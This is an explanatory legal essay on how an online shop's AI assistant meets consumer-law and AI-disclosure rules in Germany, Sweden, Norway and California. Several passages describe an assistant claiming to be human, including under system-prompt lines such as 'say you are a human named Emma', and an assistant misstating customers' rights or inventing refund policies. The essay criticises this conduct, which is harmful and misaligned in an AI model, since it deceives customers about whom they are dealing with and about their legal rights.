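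Suppose the customer in Berlin asks about her rights and the assistant replies, "Our terms are governed by Delaware law." Even if the quotation is accurate, it gives her the impression that the Court objected to in Amazon's clause, and she may conclude that German law does not help her. This can happen even with a well-drafted clause. The written terms may add that consumers keep the mandatory rights of their home country, but a model asked for a short answer may leave that out.

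*VKI v. Amazon* does not directly cover this reply, because a chat message is not a standard contract term. The customer or a consumer association would more naturally rely on the EU ban on misleading commercial practices. No judgment discussed here applies that ban to an assistant's statement about governing law, but the argument for applying it looks strong. A safer reply would say that the customer has the mandatory rights of the country where she lives and explain those rights.

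The case also distinguished between the roles of two regulations. Rome I determines which law decides whether a contract term is fair. Rome II determines which law governs an association's lawsuit to stop a practice, and it applies the law of the country whose consumers the practice affects. Max-EuP's *Consumer Contracts (PIL)* (2012) notes that Rome II also covers duties that arise from dealings before a contract. A Delaware clause in the shop's terms therefore gives the shop little protection if a German association challenges what the assistant tells people in Germany.

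Some AI companies' terms have the same defect as Amazon's. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat from the position of a consumer in the EU. Two people coded each service's terms, as archived on 6 November 2025, and resolved any differences with an adjudicator's help. The terms of five services acknowledged that the consumer's local law applies. DeepSeek's specified only Chinese law, wherever the consumer lives.

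The researchers consider DeepSeek's clause unfair under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive. No court has endorsed their conclusion, but it follows closely from *VKI v. Amazon*. They also criticise the other companies, except Google, for referring to "applicable law" without identifying it. Anthropic, for example, told users in its terms that they "may" have legal rights, without saying which other law might help them.

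DeepSeek also restricted disputes to courts in China, and Mistral to courts in France. Pandit and colleagues think EU law lets Mistral use the French courts for all EU consumers. That is hard to reconcile with *Pammer*, in which the Court explained that consumers can sue at home if the trader directs its business there. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have updated some of their terms or policies since the study. All these documents concern people who use a general chatbot directly, and the shop's own terms may choose a different law for its customers.

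### Denmark, Norway and Iceland

Denmark did not take part in Rome I. Danish courts still apply the 1980 treaty that the regulation replaced elsewhere, according to EUR-Lex's *Convention on the law applicable to contractual obligations (Rome Convention)*. The convention also lets consumers keep their home country's protections when the contract specifies another country's law, but under narrower conditions. In a typical online sale, the trader must have sent the customer a specific invitation or advertised in her country, and she must have taken all the steps needed to conclude the contract there. A customer from Copenhagen who orders the phone during a weekend in Malmö might therefore lose protection that a customer from Berlin would keep.

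Rome I is not part of Norwegian law, because the EEA Agreement does not cover choice of law. *Conflict of laws*, a guide by the Norwegian law firm Thommessen, describes the country's rules as mostly uncodified, though its Supreme Court increasingly aligns them with the EU's. EAPIL's *Norwegian Supreme Court on the Law Applicable to Emission Scandal Obligations* (2025) reports that the court has repeatedly recognised a general presumption in favour of taking Rome I and Rome II into account.

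The Supreme Court of Norway's *Choice of law* (2019) summarises a dispute over a cancelled purchase of a flat in Spain. The court applied Norwegian law to a termination agreement between a Norwegian buyer and a Spanish company, relying partly on Article 6 and on the company's directing its business towards Norway. The summary describes the buyer as living in Spain, which does not fit easily with a rule based on residence. Other links to Norway, such as the company's mainly Norwegian owners, may have supported the choice of Norwegian law.

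The phone is more complicated because, as Thommessen notes, Norway has implemented a 1955 Hague convention on sales of goods, which applies the seller's home law if the contract doesn't choose a law. A foreign shop might try to rely on this convention. However, the Consumer Purchases Act, as the Norwegian parliament adopted it in 2002, does not allow terms less favourable to the consumer than the Act itself. The customer in Oslo can probably rely on Norwegian consumer rules, but the shop should not assume that every detail of Rome I applies to her.

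Section 4 of Norway's Marketing Control Act (Lovdata, *Lov om kontroll med markedsføring og avtalevilkår mv. (markedsføringsloven)*, 2009) covers conduct and terms directed at consumers in Norway. A sales message from the assistant can therefore fall under the Act even if the customer buys nothing.

Rome I does not bind Iceland, whose courts apply Iceland's own statute on the law governing contracts. An instruction for the assistant to apply "the EU rule" in all five Nordic countries would be accurate only for Finland and Sweden.

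### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 6. Many state courts follow section 187 of the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a 1971 summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under this section, a court normally applies the law named in the contract. It may refuse if the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the transaction and there is no other reasonable basis for the choice. It may also refuse if applying the chosen law would violate a fundamental policy of another state that has a materially greater interest in the issue and whose law would otherwise apply.

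A company incorporated in Delaware can usually show a sufficient connection with that state, so the customer in Sacramento would have to identify a Californian policy fundamental enough to override the clause, whereas the customer in Berlin automatically keeps the protection of all her home country's mandatory rules. The American outcome is also harder to predict. Healy (2009), in a Duke University law journal, found that courts had applied section 187 inconsistently to consumer contracts.

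California courts have sometimes protected consumers from contract terms that apply another state's law. In *America Online v. Superior Court* (2001), a former subscriber alleged that the company kept charging him after he cancelled. The company's terms required disputes to be heard in Virginia under Virginia law. A California appeals court refused to send the case there, because Virginia law would have given California consumers weaker protection and a California consumer statute voids any waiver of the rights it grants. The customer who wants to cancel her cloud plan could make a similar argument.

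A state's statute can also specify where it applies. California's automatic renewal law applies to offers made to consumers in the state, and its bot law applies to bots that communicate with people there. The shop's Delaware clause is a poor defence if the state's attorney general enforces such a law, because California never agreed to the shop's terms.

### The four customers and a traveller

The shop in the running example offers delivery to Germany, Sweden and Norway, so it directs its business to all three. The customers in Berlin and Stockholm keep the protection of German and Swedish mandatory rules under Article 6. The customer in Oslo probably gets the same result through Norwegian case law. The customer in Sacramento can rely on the California statutes that cover her purchase, but the Delaware clause may govern the rest of her contract.

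These cases are fairly easy because each customer orders and receives the phone where they live. Now suppose a woman who lives in Berlin spends three weeks in California. She orders the phone while staying at a hotel in San Francisco, has it delivered there and writes to the assistant in English.

| What the shop can observe | Where it points | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Home address | Germany | Which country's protection Article 6 may preserve |
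| Current location | California | Whether some Californian rules on conduct apply |
| Language | No particular country | Almost nothing about where she lives |
| Delivery address | California | Perhaps that the sale belongs to the shop's American business |

She has a good argument for German law if she bought from the same online shop that serves customers in Germany. *Mühlleitner* and *Emrek* suggest that it does not matter where she placed the order or whether German advertising led her to the shop. But Article 6 also requires the contract to fall within the scope of the business that the shop directs to Germany. If she used a separate American store that charges dollars and delivers only within the United States, the shop could argue that her contract falls outside that scope, and neither judgment settles the point. If that argument succeeded, the Delaware clause could take effect.

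Protection under Article 6 can also depend on the product. The article does not cover services that the trader supplies entirely outside the consumer's home country. Max-EuP gives hotel bookings and language courses abroad as examples. A data plan that works only in the United States would probably fall under this exception. The cloud plan would not, because she can also use it in Berlin.

Her right to return the phone may therefore depend on German law, while California's bot law covers the conversation where she asks about it. If she sued in California, the court would apply its own choice-of-law rules instead of Rome I.

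If a customer orders a phone at home in Germany and only contacts the assistant from San Francisco, German law still governs the purchase. An assistant that inferred her country from her IP address or her use of English would get this wrong. When the signals conflict, the assistant should ask where she lived when she placed the order.

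## Telling customers that they are talking to an AI

All four customers ask the shop's assistant whether it is a person. The true answer is no in every case, but the law differs on whether the shop must tell customers this without being asked. The shop must do so in Berlin and Stockholm, but that duty does not yet apply in Oslo. In Sacramento, the main state law on the subject prohibits only deliberate deception.

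### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system. A shop could rely on the exception for cases where this is obvious, but not on the other exception, which covers some systems used against crime.

The fullest explanation of the duty is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), formal adoption had to wait until every translation was ready. In early November, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines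 on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered them in every official EU language except Romanian. Their formal status hardly matters to a shop, because the duty comes from the Act itself.

The duty covers only AI systems, so a chat menu that follows fixed rules to return fixed answers is exempt. The interaction also has to be direct. If an employee drafts a reply with an AI tool, checks it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee. But the European Commission does not exempt a business merely because an employee could have stepped in. If employees and an AI system take turns in one chat, customers need to know which replies come from the AI system.

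Article 50(1) applies to the provider, not the deployer. A shop that rents a finished chatbot and uses it unmodified can leave the duty to the supplier. A shop counts as a provider if it builds or commissions its own chatbot, or if it retrains someone else's system and runs it under its own name.

Many shops fall between these cases because they rent a chatbot, put their own name on it and write a long system prompt. The Commission's example of a modification is new training data, and a system prompt changes the system much less than that. But one line in the prompt, such as "never mention that you are an AI", can override the disclosure the supplier built in. These shops would be wise to act as if they were the provider and to check that the supplier's notice still appears after their changes.

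The notice must reach each customer by the start of the conversation and again at the start of each new session. The provider may use text, speech or a visible symbol, as long as it is noticeable, understandable and distinct from its surroundings. If children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to use the system, the notice must be accessible to them too.

The European Commission also lists methods that are not enough by themselves. Few customers read a clause in the terms and conditions, and the word "assistant" could describe a human. "Services on this website use AI" is too general, and "this system uses LLMs" names a technology without making clear that no human is replying.

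One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks riskier conversations, such as those involving complaints handling or legal assistance, are likely to need periodic reminders. A shop customer tracking a parcel probably needs no reminder, but one who asks what the shop owes her for a phone that failed after 30 months is making a complaint and asking about her legal rights. A permanent "AI" label next to the text box would probably meet the need without interrupting her.

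The assistant must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems to think it is a person. Suppose the customer in Stockholm writes, "Are you in the office today, or working from home?" She evidently believes she is talking to a person, so the assistant should correct her even though she hasn't asked.

### When the AI is obvious

The exception for obvious cases applies when a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would realise they are talking to an AI. The phrase comes from EU consumer law, where it describes the average consumer. A provider that wants to use the exception must work out who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market, and what an average member of that group would notice. It must also be able to demonstrate its conclusion.

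The European Commission would allow the exception only where "almost no doubt" remains. It accepts a coding tool available only to professional developers, a workplace assistant for trained staff, and the characters in a single-player game. It rejects a helpdesk chatbot whose replies users may take for a human's. It also rules out the exception when the system is open to consumers, possibly including children, elderly people or people with little knowledge of AI, to whom it would be less obvious that they are dealing with an AI.

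Almost every web shop is open to such people, so on this reading the exception is nearly useless to a shop. A court could be more generous, since the Act refers to a reasonably observant person, not the least observant one. But the Commission is right that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a model, and then decided which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, they picked it 73% of the time. A shop's assistant without such instructions might be easier to spot. Still, adding one sentence to the chat window is much easier than proving that nobody needed it.

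### Agents that contact people

AI agents that make bookings, send emails or buy things also fall under Article 50(1) if they interact with people while doing so. The shop's agent might write to a customer about a late delivery, or a customer's agent might write to the shop's staff about a return. The European Commission expects each agent to disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for.

Article 50(1) requires an agent to disclose that it is an AI but not whom it is acting for, so a court might not enforce the second disclosure. It is still sensible to include it, since an employee can't process a return without knowing whose phone it is. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact, and the Commission then wants them to build and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to meet a human. The agent should also remind the person it works for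 that it is an AI at key steps, such as when it asks her to authorise a purchase.

Purely technical exchanges between two AI systems don't need a notice if nothing in them is meant for a person. That exemption fits poorly when a customer's AI agent asks a shop's assistant about her refund rights, because the answer is meant for her. The shop's assistant should still say that it is an AI.

### What the 2026 omnibus law delayed

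The EU amended the AI Act shortly before the disclosure duty began to apply. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A shop that reads about the delays it introduced could easily think it has more time than it does.

The rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or score people's credit, were delayed the longest and now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The omnibus also postponed part of Article 50(2), which requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises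 transparency rules for AI generated content* mentions a further delay, to February 2027, for making watermark detection interoperable. Customers cannot see these marks, so the marks do not replace the notice in the chat window.

The omnibus did not delay Article 50(1). According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 even a chatbot launched in 2024 has had to disclose that it is an AI. *The EU AI Act*, by the Norwegian law firm BAHR, instead describes Article 50 as covering new systems placed on the market on or after that date. The Commission's reading looks correct, because legislators would not have needed to give older systems extra time to mark AI-generated content if Article 50 did not cover them.

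### Norway, Iceland and the British test

The AI Act does not yet bind Norway or Iceland, because the EEA Joint Committee has not added it to the EEA Agreement. The Norwegian government planned for a national AI act to take effect from late summer 2026, according to its *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, but it missed that date. In August the responsible minister hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, depending partly on negotiations with the EU, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). The government opened a consultation on the omnibus changes on 30 October, according to Teige's *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (2026). BAHR thinks the act is unlikely to take effect before mid-2027.

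Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* reproduces a December 2024 ministry note that explains some of what Norway must do to adopt the AI Act. Parliament must approve it, and the provisions that give supervisory powers to EU bodies must be adapted. Norway must otherwise adopt the regulation unchanged, so its disclosure duty should eventually match Sweden's.

Norwegian companies already have to follow the Act for AI systems used in the EU, as Digi.no notes. A shop that serves Stockholm and Oslo with one assistant would have to do extra work to remove the notice for Norwegians.

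Norway's Marketing Control Act also applies in the meantime. Like the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, it prohibits misleading statements, and omissions of information that consumers need, if they are likely to affect consumers' economic decisions. The other Nordic countries have rules based on the same directive. If the customer in Oslo asks for a human and the assistant claims to be one, it makes a false statement that may well affect what she does next. If the assistant doesn't mention that it is an AI, it is less clear whether it breaks the law, because someone has to show that she needed to know.

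British consumer law grew out of the same directive and raises the same question. The CMA's guidance on AI agents says a business should tell customers that they are dealing with one if knowing would affect their decisions, whereas Article 50(1) applies whether or not it would. Under the British test, a customer who only wants a tracking number probably does not need to know, but one who is told she has no right to a repair probably does, because she might check the answer elsewhere if she knew that software wrote it. The business has to decide before it knows what a customer will ask, so it is usually more practical to tell everybody.

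### The American states

American state laws differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online with intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is also to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A business that discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable under this law.

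These conditions make the law narrow. A shop that acts in good faith and never mentions AI does not break it. If a shop's system prompt contains "say you are a human named Emma", a prosecutor has written evidence of an intent to mislead, but must still prove that the shop did this to deceive customers about the content of the conversation and sell to them. Intent is even harder to prove if the model claims to be human without such an instruction, because the shop may not have known. The federal ban on deceptive practices would suit that case better, since it does not require proof of intent.

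Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 requires a business that uses generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when someone asks. A 2025 amendment limited this duty to clear and unambiguous requests. The Swedish customer's remark about working from home would probably not count as one, although it calls for a correction under the EU guidelines. Licensed professionals have a stricter duty in certain high-risk conversations. The amendment also protects a business from enforcement of these duties if its AI clearly identifies itself as an AI at the start and throughout the interaction.

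Under a 2025 Maine law, a business that uses a chatbot in trade must clearly tell consumers that they are not dealing with a human if a reasonable consumer could be misled into thinking they are. This applies even if the consumer doesn't ask, and nobody has to prove that the business intended to mislead. The EU rule is similar because it makes an exception when it is obvious that the customer is talking to an AI, but it puts the duty on the chatbot's provider rather than on the business using it.

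Some newer state laws regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot is human. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it should not affect an assistant that handles only orders and returns.

| Law | What triggers disclosure | May a shop stay silent if nobody asks? |
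|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Direct interaction with an AI that is not obvious | No |
| British and Norwegian consumer law | Knowing would affect the customer's decision | Depends on the conversation |
| California bot law | Intent to deceive in order to sell | Yes, without that intent |
| Utah law, for ordinary traders | A clear question from the customer | Yes |
| Maine law | A reasonable consumer could believe it is human | Only if customers would not take it for a human |

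Federal politicians have tried to replace such state laws with a single national policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

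An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override one, as can an agency that Congress has authorized to do so, and a court can strike one down. The order's objection to states forcing AI models to alter truthful output also applies poorly to chatbot disclosure laws, which require a true statement. A shop that tells every customer they are talking to an AI has little to lose whether or not the state laws survive. Even without those laws, an assistant that claimed to be human to make a sale could still breach the federal ban on deception.

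### Why sellers may resist

The commercial argument for not telling customers that they are talking to an AI comes largely from one experiment. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls offering loan renewals to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. They randomly assigned each customer to a human caller or a chatbot with a synthetic voice. Some of the customers called by the chatbot learned that it was a chatbot before the conversation began, while others learned later or not at all.

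The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient human callers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that it was a chatbot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew had much shorter conversations and considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was running the same script.

Sales fell less when the disclosure came later in the call, but EU law no longer allows this delay, because it requires notice by the start of the interaction. The result also makes it harder for a seller to justify staying silent in Britain or Norway. If disclosure changes what customers buy this much, it affects their decisions, which is what the legal tests in both countries are about.

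The number should not be applied to the shop's assistant. The company telephoned people who had not asked for a call, and its chatbot followed a tightly structured script. The shop's customers open the chat themselves, often with a problem to solve. They have also had years to get used to such systems, and Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers with earlier experience of AI, so the effect may have shrunk since 2019.

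Later research is more mixed. *Trust Me, I'm a Bot* (Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, 2022) reports two experiments on customer service. When the service was highly important to customers, disclosure reduced their trust, which made them less willing to stay with the company. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, customers who knew it was a chatbot were more willing to stay than customers who didn't, perhaps because they forgave a machine more easily than an incompetent employee.

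Better models have not removed the penalty altogether. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. A shop may therefore lose some goodwill by disclosing its assistant to a customer who is upset about a broken phone. None of these studies measured sales by a present-day shop assistant, so the loss in sales is uncertain, though it is probably far below 80%.

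### An opening message and a reply

The shop could use this opening message for everyone: "You're chatting with an AI system, not a person. I can help with orders, returns, faulty products and your cloud plan."

If a customer asks "Are you a person?", the assistant could reply, "I'm an AI system, not a person. If you'd like to talk to our staff, tell me and I'll pass this chat on." It should offer to pass the chat on only if staff will really answer. The reply avoids opening with "No" because a shop might store it as fixed text and end up answering "Are you a bot?" with "No, I'm an AI system".

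For the customers in Berlin and Stockholm, the opening message meets Article 50(1) if it appears in the chat window before they write anything, in a language they understand and in a form that a screen reader can read. The wording makes it explicit that the assistant is not human, which a friendly name and "your virtual assistant" would not do. The reply covers the duty to disclose when asked. The shop should also add the permanent "AI" label, because both customers will ask about a faulty phone and the Commission expects reminders in complaints handling.

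The customer in Oslo gets a true statement before she makes any decision, so neither message misleads her under the Marketing Control Act. The shop would not have to change either message when the AI Act takes effect in Norway.

The opening message goes beyond what California's bot law requires of an honest shop, and it protects the shop if someone later alleges an intent to deceive. It would also satisfy Maine's law. The permanent label helps in Utah, where a shop is protected from enforcement only if it discloses the AI both at the start of the conversation and throughout.

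The software should remove the AI label when an employee takes over the chat, because the label would then be false. It should restore the label when the employee hands the chat back, or the customer may think she is still writing to a person. At each handover, it should also add a short message about the change, such as "You're now chatting with our AI system again."

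## Advice on refunds, faulty goods and cancelling subscriptions

A customer may ask for a refund because she changed her mind about the phone or because it broke. The law treats these as separate claims, with different time limits and remedies. Further rules apply to the cloud plan, because a customer can either withdraw from it soon after signing up or end it later. The shop's return policy determines much of this in Sacramento but very little in Berlin, so an assistant that relies only on the policy will often be wrong.

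### A change of mind in Europe

The Consumer Rights Directive (EUR-Lex, 2022) sets the withdrawal period for distance contracts at 14 days. The period runs from the day the customer receives the goods or, for a service, from the day she makes the contract. If the customer in Berlin orders both products on 1 October and the phone arrives on 6 October, she can withdraw from the cloud plan until 15 October and from the phone purchase until 20 October. She can therefore still return the phone ten days after delivery. The customers in Stockholm and Oslo can too, since Norway's own act on withdrawal sets the same period.

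If the shop never told her about the right, she has up to 12 more months. A wrong answer in the chat probably doesn't extend the period if the order page explained the right correctly. If she then missed the deadline because she believed the assistant, she would have a stronger claim that the shop misled her.

After she withdraws, the shop has 14 days to refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, though it can wait until the phone arrives or she proves that she sent it. It must refund her through the payment method she used unless she agrees to another, so the assistant can't insist on store credit. She has 14 days to send the phone back. She normally pays the return postage, but only if the shop told her beforehand that she would have to.

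She may open the box and try the phone. If she handles it more than necessary to see how it works, the shop can deduct the loss in value, but it can't refuse the return.

The right does not cover goods made to the customer's specifications, such as a phone engraved with her name. It also does not cover sealed goods that are unsuitable for return on hygiene grounds once unsealed. The EU's Court of Justice read the hygiene exception narrowly in *slewo* (2019). It let a buyer return a mattress after he had removed the protective film, because the seller could clean the mattress and resell it. Opening a phone's box does not by itself end the customer's right to return the phone.

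The exception for digital content is easier to misapply. Someone who downloads a film immediately can lose the right of withdrawal if they expressly agreed to immediate supply, acknowledged that they would lose the right and received a confirmation. But cloud storage is a digital service, and the right to withdraw from a service ends early only when the trader has fully performed the contract. On day 10 of an ongoing monthly plan, the trader has not yet done that. The assistant should not tell a subscriber that they lost the right when they uploaded their first photo.

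She has to pay for the days she used only if she expressly asked the shop to start the service at once and the shop gave her the required information. In that case, if the plan costs €9 for 30 days and she withdraws after 10, she owes €3. In *PE Digital* (2020), a dating site charged a customer €392.96 after she withdrew from a €523.95 annual membership within four days. The Court held that the trader must normally calculate the charge in proportion to the time used, which for four days comes to less than €6.

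### The online withdrawal function

According to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*, traders who sell to consumers through websites or apps have had to offer a prominent withdrawal function since 19 June 2026. *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (Better Regulation, 2023) requires the label "withdraw from contract here" or an equally clear phrase. The function must stay available throughout the withdrawal period. The customer confirms her name, the contract and an address for the acknowledgement, then presses a second button to submit. The trader must send her an acknowledgement that records the date and time.

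The directive behind the function mainly concerns financial services, but during the negotiations the Council of the EU (2023) proposed moving the function into the general part of the Consumer Rights Directive so that it would cover all kinds of distance contracts. The rule also applies to businesses outside the EU that direct their activities to EU consumers, according to Mondaq's summary for Ireland, so the shop's incorporation in Delaware makes no difference. The function becomes mandatory in Norway only once Norway has written the new rule into its own law, though a shop with one website has little reason to hide the button from customers in Oslo before then.

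Customers can still withdraw in the older ways instead of using the withdrawal button, including by any unequivocal statement. A chat message such as "I'm withdrawing from the phone purchase" should therefore count, but a question such as "Can I return the phone?" should not. If the assistant answers a clear statement with "Please use the button on our website", the customer may think she has not withdrawn yet, or give up. The assistant should accept the statement, have the shop's software record it and send her a confirmation by email. The email helps her because, under the directive, she has to prove that she withdrew.

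### A change of mind in the United States

American law gives buyers no general right to return an online purchase. The nearest federal equivalent is the FTC's Cooling-Off Rule, which gives a buyer until midnight of the third business day after the sale to cancel a purchase of $25 or more made at her home, or of $130 or more made at a temporary location such as a hotel room or fairground. The rule is meant to protect buyers from pressure by a salesperson at the door, and it does not cover sales made entirely online. A model may nevertheless misapply it and tell a customer in Sacramento who bought online that she had "three days to cancel". This may also make her think she missed a deadline that never applied to her.

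States add cancellation rights for particular products. Since October 2026, for example, California has let buyers return many used cars within three days, but it has no such rule for phones.

California instead regulates what shops disclose about their policies. Section 17538 of its Business and Professions Code requires an online seller to show a Californian buyer its return and refund policy before taking payment. Under section 1723 of the Civil Code, a retailer must conspicuously display its policy unless it offers a full refund, an equal exchange or a combination of the two for at least seven days after purchase. If the retailer breaks that rule, a customer who returns the goods within 30 days can claim the purchase price. Section 1723 mentions cash registers, shop entrances, tags and order forms, so a court would have to decide whether an online checkout counts as an order form.

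These California rules let a shop refuse returns of opened phones if it discloses that policy properly. The correct answer for the Sacramento customer on day 10 therefore depends on the shop's policy, and the assistant needs the current text to answer accurately. If the assistant invents a more generous policy, the customer may try to hold the shop to it, as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada.

### Faulty goods in Germany and the Nordic countries

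The legal guarantee covers faults that a phone had at delivery, even if they appear later, but not a screen that the customer cracked. The seller is responsible for this guarantee, so an assistant gives bad advice if it sends every customer with a broken phone to the manufacturer. A manufacturer's warranty is separate and voluntary, and a customer may have claims under both.

The Sale of Goods Directive requires at least two years of seller liability and lets member states go further. The results differ considerably.

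| Place | How long the seller is liable | Is a phone that fails after 30 months still covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Two years | Usually not |
| Sweden | Three years | Yes |
| Norway | Two years, or five for goods meant to last substantially longer | Yes |
| Denmark | Two years | Usually not |
| Finland | No fixed limit; depends on how long such goods should last | Probably, for a good phone |
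| California (implied warranty) | As long as the written warranty, but at least 60 days and at most one year | Usually not |

Norway's longer period comes from section 27 of its Consumer Purchases Act and depends on how long the goods, or parts of them, are meant to last in ordinary use. Sellers and consumers disagreed about whether it covered mobile phones until the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the five-year limit applies to them. Because the section also refers to parts, a customer with a worn-out battery has a weaker case than one whose circuit board has failed.

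A claim made in time can still fail for lack of proof. The directive requires national law to presume, for at least a year, that a fault was there at delivery unless the seller proves otherwise. Germany, Denmark and Finland use one year, and Sweden uses two. By month 30 the presumption has expired in all four countries and in Norway, so the customers in Stockholm and Oslo would have to show that the fault, or the weakness that caused it, was there from the start. A technician's report or a known defect in that model could be enough. Before promising anything, the assistant should ask what happened to the phone.

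If the claim succeeds, the customer can normally choose between repair and replacement. The shop can refuse her choice if it is impossible or would cost disproportionately more than the other option. The shop must repair or replace the item free of charge, within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to her. She can usually demand a price reduction or a refund only if repair or replacement fails, for instance because the shop refuses to act or the fault returns. A serious fault can justify an immediate refund, but the assistant would overstate her rights if it promised one for every fault.

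The answer for Germany is "usually not", rather than just "your two years are over", because a customer can still have a claim after two years in some cases. If a fault first appears in month 23, she has four months from then to pursue it. She also has longer if the seller deliberately concealed the fault. The seller of a phone must also ensure that she receives updates, including security updates, for as long as she can reasonably expect them. If the phone failed in month 30 because a necessary update never came, she may still have a claim against the shop.

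### Faulty goods in California

California's main consumer warranty law, the Song-Beverly Consumer Warranty Act, gives most new consumer goods sold at retail in the state an implied warranty of merchantability, which means the goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose. This implied warranty lasts as long as the product's written warranty, if that length is reasonable, but never less than 60 days or more than a year.

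A buyer may still have a claim after the one-year maximum. In *Mexia v. Rinker Boat Company* (2009), a man sued more than three years after he bought a boat whose engine corroded, and a California appeals court let his case proceed. It reasoned that a hidden defect present at the sale breaches the warranty at that time, even if the buyer discovers it after the warranty period, and that the buyer has four years from the sale to sue. Some federal judges have declined to follow this reading. The customer in Sacramento thus has a possible claim in month 30, but she has to prove that the defect existed when she bought the phone, because the law does not presume this.

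The order of remedies also differs. Under a written warranty, the manufacturer gets a reasonable number of attempts to repair the phone before it must replace the phone or refund the price. If the implied warranty is breached, the buyer can seek damages, and she may get her money back if she returns the phone promptly. California's Right to Repair Act requires manufacturers to supply parts, tools and repair instructions for many electronic products for up to seven years. This helps her get the phone fixed, but she pays for the repair.

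### What changed in the EU in 2026

Two EU directives changed what a shop must tell customers about repairs and guarantees in 2026. One of them, a 2024 directive on repair that member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, gives customers who choose repair under the legal guarantee a one-time 12-month extension of the seller's liability. Before providing a remedy, the shop must tell customers that they can choose between repair and replacement, and that choosing repair may extend the shop's liability. An assistant that automatically offers a replacement would fail to give customers this information.

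The extension applies only to sales made from 31 July 2026. A phone that is 30 months old in December 2026 was sold in mid-2024, so the extension doesn't apply to it. If a buyer in Berlin bought a phone on or after that date and the shop repaired it under the guarantee in the first two years, the shop's liability would last three years and cover a failure in month 30.

The repair directive also requires manufacturers of phones and some other products to repair them, free or at a reasonable price, after the seller's liability ends. This duty is tied to design rules for phones placed on the market since June 2025, so older phones may not be covered. For newer phones, telling a customer "we owe you nothing" will be an incomplete answer even when the shop is no longer liable.

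Since 27 September 2026, EU traders have also had to display a standard notice about the legal guarantee, which gives the two-year minimum and adds that national law may provide longer. An assistant can easily introduce an error by shortening this to "you have a two-year guarantee", which is correct for a customer in Berlin but not for one in Stockholm, where the guarantee lasts three years.

### Cancelling a subscription in Europe

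After the 14 days, the customer can no longer withdraw from the cloud plan, but she can cancel it for the future. EU law regulates cancellation less closely than withdrawal. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act* points out that the law requires an online function for withdrawal but not for ordinary cancellation. The ban on unfair commercial practices prevents traders from obstructing cancellation, and the European Commission's guidance on the ban recommends that leaving be as easy as joining. Freshfields thinks it is unclear what traders must do to satisfy such an abstract principle.

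Member states have filled this gap with their own rules. Germany requires a visible cancellation button that works in a few clicks without an account, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. If the shop leaves it out, a German customer can end the contract at any time without notice. German rules on standard terms also cap the notice period for most plans of this kind at one month.

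A German trader is not allowed to require a signed letter for cancellation. A chat message that identifies the customer and clearly ends the plan is probably enough, at least if she can save it. The assistant should treat "cancel my cloud plan" as notice of cancellation and confirm the end date, instead of telling her she must use the cancellation button.

For Stockholm and Oslo, the starting points are the notice period in the contract, as long as the term is fair, and the ban on unfair obstacles to cancelling. The Norwegian Consumer Council and other groups used that ban against Amazon, which made Prime customers go through several pages of warnings and choices before they could leave. In 2022 Amazon agreed with the European Commission to let consumers in the EU and the EEA cancel in two clicks. Only Amazon made that commitment, but a shop whose assistant asks five questions before accepting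 a cancellation would have trouble explaining how its process differs from Amazon's old one.

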